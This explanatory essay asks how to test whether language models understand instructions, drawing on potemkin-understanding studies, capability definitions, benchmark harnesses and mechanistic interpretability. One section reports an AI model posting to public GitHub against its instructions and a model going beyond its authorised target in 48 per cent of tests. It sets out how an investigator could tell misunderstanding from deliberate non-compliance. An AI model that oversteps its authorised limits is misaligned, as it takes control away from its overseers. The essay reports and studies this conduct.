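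People rarely ask so much of one another. Once the driver has answered three questions properly, the dispatcher stops checking and sends her out. Three passes alone are compatible with a failure rate of 63 per cent, so his confidence must rest partly on his experience of other people. He has given instructions to hundreds of drivers, and those who answered such questions properly nearly always coped with permits and detours as well. He also knows that nobody could have memorised a table of replies. Given this background, her three answers only need to show that she speaks English and was listening.

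The same experience supports Shieber's description of how defenders of the Turing Test think. After an hour's conversation with Pietro in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he is faking fluency to win a scholarship, because no human being could get through the hour without being fluent. Pietro's fluency includes what he could say tomorrow on subjects that haven't come up, and we are confident about that because of what we know about people who speak Italian.

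Some sets of questions depend on this kind of knowledge, including keystone sets. Among humans, only someone who has the concept answers every question in a keystone set correctly. The dispatcher's experience with drivers gives him no such record for a new kind of system. The delivery company could build one by checking whether systems that answer the easy questions correctly also handle permits, floods and dispatchers who confuse one bridge with another. It would have to check again whenever the makers changed the design enough to make the old results unreliable.

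## Testing whether language models understand what they are told

Psychologists tell young children a story to test whether they grasp that other people can have false beliefs. In the story, someone puts an object in one place and leaves, and somebody else moves it. A child who keeps track of beliefs expects the first person to look where she left it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved about as many newly written stories of this kind as six-year-olds do.

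In another version of the test, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. In 2023 Ullman changed the story to make the bag transparent. The older model GPT-3.5 passed the original version but often answered the new one as if the person could not see the popcorn. Presumably few people who pass the original would make that mistake, so tests of people do not need to check for it.

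Wrong answers can also mislead. Keller and Eisenmann describe work from 2025 in which Pi and colleagues examined models' mistakes on Ullman's stories. Many of the mistakes occurred because the models didn't work out that people can see through a transparent bag, rather than because they failed to represent beliefs. When the researchers stated explicitly that people could see through the bag, many of the errors disappeared.

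### Keystone sets

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a formal account of why a short exam works for people. Let X be the set of all statements relevant to a concept. An interpretation f of the concept marks each statement in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and one interpretation, f*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have, including mistaken ones. A keystone set S is then a minimal set of statements from X such that

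if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Anyone who gets everything in S right must therefore have the correct interpretation, at least if the person is human.

Suppose the dispatcher says the bridge is "closed until Friday", meaning that it will open on Friday, and people misread him in only two ways. Some think it is also closed on Friday, and some learners of English confuse "until" with "from". In the table, 1 means that the bridge is closed on that day.

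| Interpretation | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A person who includes Friday | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A person who confuses "until" with "from" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A possible AI system | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For people, the question about Friday is a keystone set by itself, because both human misreadings lead to the wrong answer. The AI system in the last row answers it correctly but would send a van to a closed bridge on Thursday. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

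A question about Thursday would reveal this system's mistake, but not the mistake of a system that answers 1, 1, 0, 1. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to mark four days, and if a system could produce any of them, the examiner would have to ask about all four days. Real models are more predictable than that, because training shapes their mistakes. But a keystone set made for people is a sound test of a model only if people could also make every misreading the model might make, and nobody knows models' mistakes as well as teachers know their pupils'.

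### Models that could define a concept but not use it

To test models for potemkin understanding, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what a haiku is. They tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Nash equilibrium) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models were Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL.

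The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Whenever a definition was correct, the researchers gave the model three kinds of task that required using the concept.

| Task | Example | Published "potemkin rate" | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | Write an example of the concept that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
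| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to get their published classification rate, so that a model guessing yes or no, which would be wrong half the time, would score 1. The models varied most at generating examples, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23 per cent of the time and Qwen2-VL 62 per cent.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but the words it then produced for a poem didn't rhyme as the scheme requires. When asked about the result, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

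A definition alone may be a poor keystone, since a teacher would also want to see a pupil apply it a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried larger keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions.

They also checked whether models were consistent. A model wrote five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then judged in a separate query whether each one was an example. If it had a consistent misunderstanding, its judgements would match what it had intended to write, even when both were wrong. Across nine models, about 11 per cent of the time a model judged an intended example to be a non-example, or the reverse. The figure was 32 per cent for GPT-4o but under 2 per cent for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering.

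A model can be very consistent by one measure and inconsistent by another. In another procedure, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them, and later graded its answers. It was also told to write versions of the answers containing a subtle mistake, and it graded those too. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31 per cent of the time on average, and about 33 per cent of the time for o3-mini.

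Mancoridis and colleagues call the published rate from this procedure a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But calling it a lower bound assumes that every disagreement reveals a misunderstanding. In their example, Claude considers how two people are related if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly says they are third cousins but later rejects that answer. Someone who understands family trees could make the same slip.

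### What the failures show

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions to pass exams without being able to apply them. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The post also points out that nobody gave people the same tasks. Its author guesses that they would fail less often than the models did, but without a comparison it is hard to say by how much.

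The post wrongly halves all three published rates, which gives about 20 per cent for generating and editing. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rate. Gemini 2.0's rate of 1.00 for generating examples in game theory, for instance, means that it failed every time, not half the time.

That result depends as much on the task as on the model. Some of the game-theory prompts required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A person might understand the idea and still get the numbers wrong. When Gemini had to write examples of psychological biases instead, it failed only 18 per cent of the time.

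The classification of biases has a different weakness. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged whether each writer showed a particular bias. The majority's judgement counted as correct, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the psychologist who disagreed with the other two.

Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry about difficulty by giving selected examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. These examples are good evidence that some of the failures are unlike human ones, but we can't tell from them how many are. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the related danger of "anthropofabulation", Buckner's name for judging other creatures or machines against an exaggerated view of human competence. An examiner does this if she excuses people's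 mistakes but demands near-perfect answers from a model.

All seven models are from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often a current system would fail. But they show that a system can define nearly every concept correctly and still misapply many of them, so a company can't assume that a system that explains a concept well will also apply it well.

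### Failures that don't show incompetence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A student may fail an exam through nerves despite knowing the material, or pass by cheating without knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers usually apply this distinction to language models in only one direction, readily doubting that a success shows competence but being slow to question whether a failure shows a lack of it.

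A competent model might still fail a test for several reasons. One is that the test demands something extra. Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to English grammar: asking it whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, and checking which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Comparing the probabilities often gave better results, because it didn't require the model to make a judgement about grammar and report it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a model that can't answer a false-belief test in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right ending.

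Unequal conditions can have the same effect. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

A model may also need more computation. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It read about someone putting glow sticks in jars who needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, it favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more it favoured "glow sticks". Finally, a network that has learned a general method may go wrong because answers it memorised earlier interfere with that method.

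A determined defender could excuse every failure this way, so Millière and Rathkopf set two requirements. The extra demand must actually make performance worse, and it must be conceptually separate from the competence under test. The second requirement can be hard to judge. When researchers rearranged the alphabet in a set of letter puzzles, models got worse at completing the analogies. Some concluded that the models couldn't reason by analogy in general, while others blamed the counting that the new puzzles required. Millière and Rathkopf favour the counting explanation.

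The bridge sentence raises the same difficulty. A system that gives the wrong answer because nobody told it today's date may still understand "until Friday". But if it can't work out that Thursday comes before Friday even with a calendar and plenty of time, it is hard to argue that it understands the phrase and merely has trouble with dates.

### What it takes for a model to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition meant to allow for both lucky successes and excusable failures. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More exactly, a model is able to do A if, and only if, there are some background conditions in which the following holds reliably across the relevant questions:

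if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at doing A, then the model succeeds in doing A.

The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. "Trying" is shorthand for the explanation of the output and doesn't imply that the model has a will. The definition resembles Block's account of a capacity, except that trying replaces the inner state.

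Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. Its output should change when a relevant part of the input changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant part changes. Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers "57". If it is trying to add, it should answer "58" when 24 replaces 23, and still answer "57" when "plus" replaces "+". But suppose the user had first told it to answer "57" to everything, and it was following that instruction. Replacing 23 with 24 would then make no difference. The model would have given the right sum without trying to add, so its answer would not be evidence that it can add.

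A language model can score well on a test of understanding by using shortcuts. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, but much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote so that those rules would give the wrong answer.

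To evaluate a model, Harding and Sharadin recommend asking many questions under several sets of conditions, discarding the answers that weren't attempts, and checking whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set. This method can discard answers that look more like failures to understand. Suppose a system always says "No" when asked about crossing on Thursday, even after being told that the bridge has reopened. Because its answer doesn't respond to a relevant change, the behavioural test would treat it as a non-attempt. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about crediting a model with an ability if it attempts only a narrow range of questions, so an examiner should report how many answers she discarded, and why.

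As with a person's capacities, the background conditions must bring out an ability the model already has, so a prompt that taught it what "until" means wouldn't count.

Harding and Sharadin accept that their behavioural test can't distinguish two capabilities that would lead to the same behaviour in every condition. They suggest that "genuine" understanding of meaning and sensitivity to which words occur together may be such a pair. The test can support only a claim about what a system reliably does with sentences. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends describing capabilities in such functional terms and not treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires.

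### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra took the ARC-AGI-3 test, in which the player has to figure out how unfamiliar games work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results, which differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

| Harness | What the model carries forward | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
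| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That was 34 points higher than its score with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. What Astra could carry forward therefore mattered more than how much it reasoned at each step.

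The results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also depended on how it was run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and compress its history.

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, Astra's 99.9 per cent is good evidence that it can solve these games, and its lower score shows that it does so less reliably when it has only its notes to go on. One could object that the Provider Adapter is part of what is being tested, so the two scores are for different systems. Harding and Sharadin regard whether to count such software as part of the system as largely a matter of convention, though they think that especially complex surrounding software can amount to a new model. Either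 way, models should be compared using the same harness. TNW points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness.

An assistant that has to remember on Thursday what the dispatcher told it on Tuesday depends on the software around it, much as a model taking ARC-AGI-3 does, although ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model understands sentences. If the assistant forgets the closure because the software deletes old messages, the company has found a fault in the software and learned little about whether the assistant understood the dispatcher.

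### Misunderstanding an instruction and disobeying it

Suppose a dispatcher tells an AI assistant, "Keep the van off the north bridge until Friday," and on Thursday the assistant sends the van across it. The assistant may have misunderstood him, perhaps by taking "until Friday" to mean through Wednesday. It may have understood but been unable to comply, because its route planner ignores closures or because it lost track of the message during a long day's work. Or it may have understood, been able to keep the van off the bridge, and sent it across anyway because that was quicker.

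In July 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had gone against its instructions by posting to public GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An investigator would need to see how such a model responds to further questions and changes to tell which kind of failure this was, because the post alone doesn't show it.

| What the investigator does | If it misunderstood | If it couldn't carry out the instruction | If it didn't comply |
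|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which of several new cases the instruction forbids | It gets some of them wrong | It gets them right | It gets them right, if it answers frankly |
| Repairs its tools and repeats the instruction just before it acts | It makes the same mistake | It follows the instruction | It may still break the instruction |
| Makes the forbidden action useless for finishing the task | It makes the same mistake | It fails about as often as before | It breaks the instruction less often |
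| Shows it what it did and asks whether that was allowed | It sees nothing wrong | It recognises the mistake | It recognises the breach, if it answers frankly |

No single row is decisive. A model may be able to recite the instruction but not apply it, just as models could define some concepts they couldn't use, so the new cases matter more than a paraphrase. A model might also give false answers about what it understood, much as the driver pretended not to follow the dispatcher. Changing what the model has to gain is useful here because the investigator can watch what it does instead of relying on what it says about itself. If a model posts publicly only when that helps it finish a task, and privately the rest of the time, it can evidently tell public posting from private.

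OpenAI has since tested whether models go beyond what they are authorised to do when a task is difficult or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in ordinary use, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and that Astra never did. These are a developer's figures for its own product, and they don't show why the models acted as they did. To conclude that Sol understood the limit and ignored it, we would want to know how often it crossed the limit when the task was easy. If it hardly ever did, misunderstanding would be an unlikely explanation.

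### Testing an assistant on the bridge sentence

On Tuesday the dispatcher tells the delivery company's new assistant, "The north bridge is closed until Friday." The assistant can answer questions, read a map and book routes. The company's examiners want to know whether it has understood him.

Testers might begin by asking the assistant to paraphrase what it was told or translate it into Polish. A good answer makes it unlikely that the assistant has mistaken the meaning of "closed" or "until", but it is weak evidence about anything else. A bad paraphrase is more informative, if the assistant can paraphrase other sentences of the same length.

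Next, the examiners could ask what follows from the closure. If a wedding party wants to cross on Thursday to reach a church on the far bank, the assistant should point out that the party needs another route. This would support the claim that the assistant connects the closure with dates and getting across the river. The examiners should make up details that are unlikely to have appeared together in the assistant's training text, so that it can't repeat a familiar answer.

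For each row of the table, they can then make one change to the background facts and ask in a fresh conversation, "Can the van cross the north bridge on Thursday?"

| Change | Right answer |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| "Closed" becomes "shut" | No |
| The dispatcher first complains about the rain | No |
| "Until Friday" becomes "until Thursday" | Yes |
| "North" becomes "south" in the dispatcher's message | Yes |
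| He adds that the crew finished early and reopened the bridge on Wednesday | Yes |

An assistant that always gave the same answer, whether "Yes" or "No", would get half of these right. If an assistant gets all six right, that is good evidence that its answers depend on the parts of the message that matter. If it fails only on the last row, it may have understood the sentence but be poor at combining it with later information. The examiners could check this by putting both facts in a single message.

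The examiners should also test whether the assistant acts on what it was told. If it books the southern route for Thursday without a reminder, the information is guiding its actions as well as its answers. If it answers every question correctly but books the northern route, the examiners should first check the booking software and then see whether the northern route offered some advantage, such as an earlier delivery. If neither explains the booking, the assistant probably has potemkin understanding, meaning that it can talk about the closure but can't use that information to choose a route.

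Finally, they could test whether the assistant corrects its own mistakes. They would collect plans it had made, including some that wrongly cross the north bridge on Thursday, and ask it in a new conversation which ones conflict with the dispatcher's message. They would need to include correct plans too, because otherwise a system that objected to every plan would seem to pass. An assistant that picks out the faulty plans can use the message to judge its own work, like the child who crossed out 28 after counting the marbles. It may still need to check its plans before acting on them, as GPT-4o needed to check its rhymes.

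The examiners should also check whether the assistant fails different tests on the same sentences. Suppose they run all five kinds of test on each of 100 sentences, and the assistant passes each kind 90 times. If its errors on the five kinds are unrelated, it will pass all five on about 59 sentences, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If the same ten sentences cause all the errors, it will pass all five on 90.

The average score is 90 per cent in both cases, but the two cases support different conclusions. If the errors fall on the same sentences, the assistant probably either takes in a sentence or doesn't, though the examiners would have to make sure that those ten sentences weren't simply harder to read. A good paraphrase would then be a reliable sign that the van will take the right road, as it usually is with a human driver. If the errors are unrelated, the company can't judge the booking from a good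 paraphrase and has to check it separately.

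## What the inside of a system adds to its answers

Three hundred good answers don't establish how a system would respond to a question nobody has asked. This is why Sloman wanted to know how a machine works before crediting it with understanding. A description of a mechanism is also finite, but it might cover every input the mechanism can receive. In a 1981 paper, the philosopher Gareth Evans described a tiny language in which two speakers could give all the same answers and still differ internally.

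### Evans's two speakers

*How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) describes a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The names might stand for bridges, for example, and the predicates might include "is closed". One description of what a speaker knows has 100 rules, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21 rules. Ten specify which bridge each name stands for, ten specify what a bridge must be like for each predicate to be true of it, and the last specifies that a sentence is true if its predicate is true of the bridge its name stands for.

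A speaker who understands a hundred sentences, built from ten names and ten predicates, could have a separate rule for each sentence or general rules for the names and predicates. Asking her about all hundred wouldn't show which she has, because both descriptions predict that she will understand every sentence correctly. Evans thought there was still a fact about which description was true, because he took a disposition to be an underlying state that causes the responses. A speaker with separate rules has a hundred such states. A speaker with general rules has one for each name and each predicate, and each state helps cause her responses to ten sentences. The two speakers would therefore learn and lose sentences differently.

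| What happens | Speaker with 100 sentence rules | Speaker with 21 general rules |
|---|---|---|
| She learns 19 sentences, which combine one name with every predicate and one predicate with every name | She understands those 19 | She can understand the other 81 too |
| An injury destroys one state | She loses one sentence | She loses ten |
| An injury destroys two states, which for the second speaker are one name and one predicate | She loses two sentences | She loses 19 |

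Evans denied that these states are beliefs. A person who believes that a substance is poisonous may avoid it, hide it from her children, give it to an enemy or take small doses to build up resistance. A rat that once fell ill from the substance just avoids it. Evans thought that a speaker's grasp of a rule about one word is more like the rat's state, because its only use is to help her work out what sentences mean. On this view, a fixed set of narrow states can contribute to the driver's open-ended responses, which vary so much because her beliefs and wants vary.

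Wright agrees that evidence about learning and loss would be significant, but he doubts that it favours the 21 rules as an account of meaning. One could keep the hundred rules and add that a single brain state is involved whenever the speaker understands a sentence containing a given name. He also notes that Evans counts only twenty states for 21 rules. A speaker with those twenty states is already disposed to combine names and predicates correctly, so the last rule describes no further disposition, yet without it the other rules don't give the meaning of any sentence.

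Wright also worries that Evans's definitions are circular. Evans defines understanding a name as a readiness to judge sentences correctly if one understands their predicates, and he defines understanding a predicate in terms of names. Wright accepts that this matches the ordinary notion of understanding a word, but he wants a disposition to be described so that we can tell independently when it will show itself. He also thinks Evans was wrong to treat brain science as decisive, since we would use evidence about what people learn and lose to decide which theory of the brain to accept.

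These doubts are about whether causes inside a speaker can show which theory of meaning is right. They don't affect Evans's point that speakers with the same outputs can have different inner causes, and that these causes affect what happens next. Wright suggests starting with a program. For example, someone could write a program that works out a pigeon's way home from what the bird senses, and then ask whether pigeons embody it, without expecting one brain state for each rule.

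### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the procedure a trained neural network carries out. A network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer using weights, which are numbers set during training. Researchers can record all these numbers and alter any of them, so they can cause the kind of selective loss that Evans could only imagine.

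The classic case is a small network trained to add modulo 113, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. For 55 and 71, the sum is 126, so the answer is 13. The inputs run from 0 to 112, which makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

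Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat addition as rotation:

1. It places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines the points for a and b, using cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and the matching formula for the sine.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c).
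4. It does this at five frequencies, adds the scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

There is no separate step for the remainder, because 113 steps bring a number back to where it started. The right answer always scores 1. At a frequency of 1, the neighbouring answers would score about 0.998, and a slight inaccuracy could put one of them ahead. The five frequencies the network uses separate them much more clearly. These are the scores for 55 + 71 if all five count equally:

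| Frequency k | Score for 13 | Score for 12 or 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 |

A wrong answer c could score 1 on one of the circles only if k × (a + b − c) were a multiple of 113. That is impossible, because 113 is prime and divides neither k nor a + b − c. A network that followed the procedure exactly would therefore get all 12,769 sums right, and we could know this without checking each one.

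The real network only approximately follows the formula, which accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in its final scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from those scores, the network's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the right answers, rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent. This resembles Evans's evidence from injury. Removing a few frequencies would have little effect on a network that had memorised each sum separately, but it would make a network that uses them for every sum do worse on all of them. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) confirms that the explanation meets a set of formal conditions, but also reports that simple versions of the analysis don't capture all of the network's behaviour.

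A computer can run all 12,769 pairs, so nobody needed the mechanism to find out whether the network could add. For a system too big to test completely, a description of the mechanism would have to be enough to support claims about untested inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) took a step towards this in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. They point out that the 2023 account described one layer's inputs and outputs but not how the layer works. In a similar network that adds modulo 59, they found that the neurons in this layer together approximate an integral, much as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. They used this to calculate a limit on the layer's error that holds for every input, without running them all. The limit, which comes from the mechanism rather than from a sample of answers, is loose and doesn't prove that every sum is right.

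The network that Yip and colleagues studied also uses the "pizza" method, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles as the "clock" method above does. If the points are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the centre and gives little indication of the answer, so the network compensates with extra frequencies. Both methods produce the right sums, but someone who knows which one a network uses knows which pairs to check most carefully. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing only the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task.

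### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller language models, adds 36 and 59. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, report that two pathways work in parallel. One uses stored associations to estimate that the sum is around 92. The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

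When asked how it got 95 in an addition problem, Claude describes the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. That method is sound, but the model didn't use it to get the answer, so an examiner can't treat the explanation as a report of the mechanism. The explanation still shows that the model can describe a correct method, and many people who add quickly would also struggle to say how they do it.

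Whether the model is adding or only guessing cleverly depends on how its pathways combine. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to pick out the right one. Two pathways that are each too crude to give the sum can therefore give it exactly together, as long as the estimate is that close. Levesque would probably call this an unusual way of adding, since it splits the problem and combines the results. Knowing the method also shows that it could fail on sums for which the model's estimate is poor.

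Other models have more general mechanisms. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6, then converts 14 into February. If an assistant worked out dates this way, its success with one weekday would be much stronger evidence that it would succeed with another than if it had memorised each case.

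### Three grades of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings like these to distinguish three grades of understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. Their account relies on features, which are directions in a model's activation space that represent something, and circuits, which are groups of model components that carry out a procedure together.

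| Grade | What the model has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that connects many descriptions of one thing | Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures |
| State-of-the-world | Connections between features that represent facts, including facts that change | Othello-GPT, trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, keeps track of the discs on the board |
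| Principled | A circuit that applies a general procedure instead of recalling cases | The small network adds modulo 113 |

For the bridge sentence, a system with the first grade of understanding would recognise the north bridge under other descriptions. A system with the second would keep track of whether the bridge is open. A system with the third might have one procedure for working out whether any given day falls within any closure.

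The grades are useful because a system can have one without having much of another. But calling the third the highest seems odd for the small network, which has a general method for one task but can't count marbles, recognise a wrong total or do anything else with numbers. A child who crosses out 28 after counting 38 marbles connects addition with its uses. Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which is fixed by the end of training, from the "fluid" kind needed to find a new rule on the spot. They thought language models were weak at fluid understanding, but the ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 suggest that newer models are much better at it.

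They also found that the grades don't replace one another as a model improves. The same model may use a general circuit, a memorised phrase and a rough rule of thumb at once, a combination they call a "motley mix". Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, possibly because simpler rules are enough when few moves remain.

### Several mechanisms at once

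Queloz and Beckmann (2026) call a system "polyphonic" if its answers come from many mechanisms of uneven reliability working in parallel. These mechanisms may support, duplicate or interfere with one another. In one study, researchers searched the older model GPT-2 twenty times for a small part of the network that could do a given task by itself. They found several such parts with little overlap, so the ability had no single location in the network.

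Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if its output comes from "sound circuitry". By this they mean inner parts whose connections match the connections that matter in the subject, and which would therefore give reliable results if they were in control. The model must contain such circuitry, the case must activate it in the right way, and it must determine the output. Each condition can fail separately:

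- A model trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan sometimes made impossible turns. Researchers later recovered an accurate street map from its activations and traced the errors to the part that locates the taxi on the map.
- Another model has a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible can outweigh it.
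- A version of GPT-2 sorted film reviews into positive and negative quite well by relying on actors' names. Its answers were often right although the circuitry behind them was unsound.

So whether an answer is right doesn't establish whether the mechanism behind it is good. Finding a crude rule of thumb doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding either, since the estimate of 92 is crude and still helps to produce exactly 95. And if a known circuit is inactive in some case, another sound circuit may be performing the same function.

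This makes it hard to give a yes-or-no answer to whether a model understands rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues saw potemkin understanding in GPT-4o's failure to follow the ABAB scheme it had explained. Queloz and Beckmann object that the model's answers alone can't show whether the circuitry for rhyming was missing, inactive or outweighed. The poem is bad in each case, but the remedy differs. The model might need further training, or it might only need to reason longer before it answers.

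Queloz and Beckmann therefore judge a model's understanding only for a particular task, range of cases and set of working conditions. Within those limits, they distinguish how strongly the understanding controls what the model does from how deep it is, which depends on how accurate and general the model's circuitry is. Schwitzgebel reached a similar conclusion about half-held beliefs by looking only at dispositions. Queloz and Beckmann's account still relies on dispositions, because whether circuitry counts as sound depends partly on what it would do in cases that may never arise. But their account also lets an examiner look inside the model for something that would explain why the circuitry would behave that way.

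### Parts that nobody has explained

Researchers can't yet completely describe any large language model. To trace Claude's answers, they train a replacement network whose parts are easier to interpret, draw a graph of how these parts affect one another on a single prompt, and remove most of the graph's connections. Whatever the replacement fails to reproduce goes into "error" terms that nobody can interpret. Nanda and colleagues had to do a lot of manual work to analyse even the small addition network.

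Queloz and Beckmann reply that a doctor or dispatcher needs only enough evidence about the kind of task at hand, not a complete description. They regard the results from small models as proof that networks of this type can form general procedures. This is a good reply for claims about what a model contains. If researchers find a circuit for dates and show that it produces the assistant's answers about closures, the company has reason to expect good answers about closures it hasn't tested.

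But the assistant would answer correctly whatever anyone said only if nothing else in it interfered. Somebody who read only part of Levesque's adding pamphlet could miss the extra line about 7777777777. Similarly, a partial description of a large model can show that a sound circuit exists but can't rule out a rare exception in the part nobody has explained. Yip and colleagues also warn that an unexplained layer makes strong guarantees harder to give. Evidence from inside a large model is therefore more useful for choosing which questions to ask than for making further questions unnecessary.

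### Checking the labels

Researchers label one feature inside Claude "Golden Gate Bridge" because it becomes active when the bridge comes up and reaches its highest levels only then. Wright's complaint about Evans applies here too, since the theory of what is inside rests on observations of how the system responds. The tools for finding features can also mislead. Beckmann and Queloz note that sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to separate a model's overlapping features, sometimes pick up statistical artefacts.

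What researchers find inside a network also depends on the mathematical description they choose. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a much messier method than those that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from analysing multiplication with a tool suited to addition. A more suitable tool shows that a network multiplying modulo 113 uses logarithms to convert multiplication into addition.

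The best reply comes from experiments that change an inner state but keep the input the same. In Othello-GPT, researchers altered the activations that seemed to represent one disc, switching it from black to white. The model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and suggested asking about visual disturbances, which fit preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When researchers suppressed the feature they had labelled "preeclampsia", the model's first suggestion became loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

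Researchers still judge these experiments by what the model does, but the experiments test a prediction that no ordinary exam can, about what the model would say if the question stayed the same and one inner state were different. A label that predicts such changes is more than a summary of the inputs that activate a feature, though how much more depends on the intervention. Researchers also made Claude 3 Sonnet claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge, but only by holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, which is weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily uses that feature.

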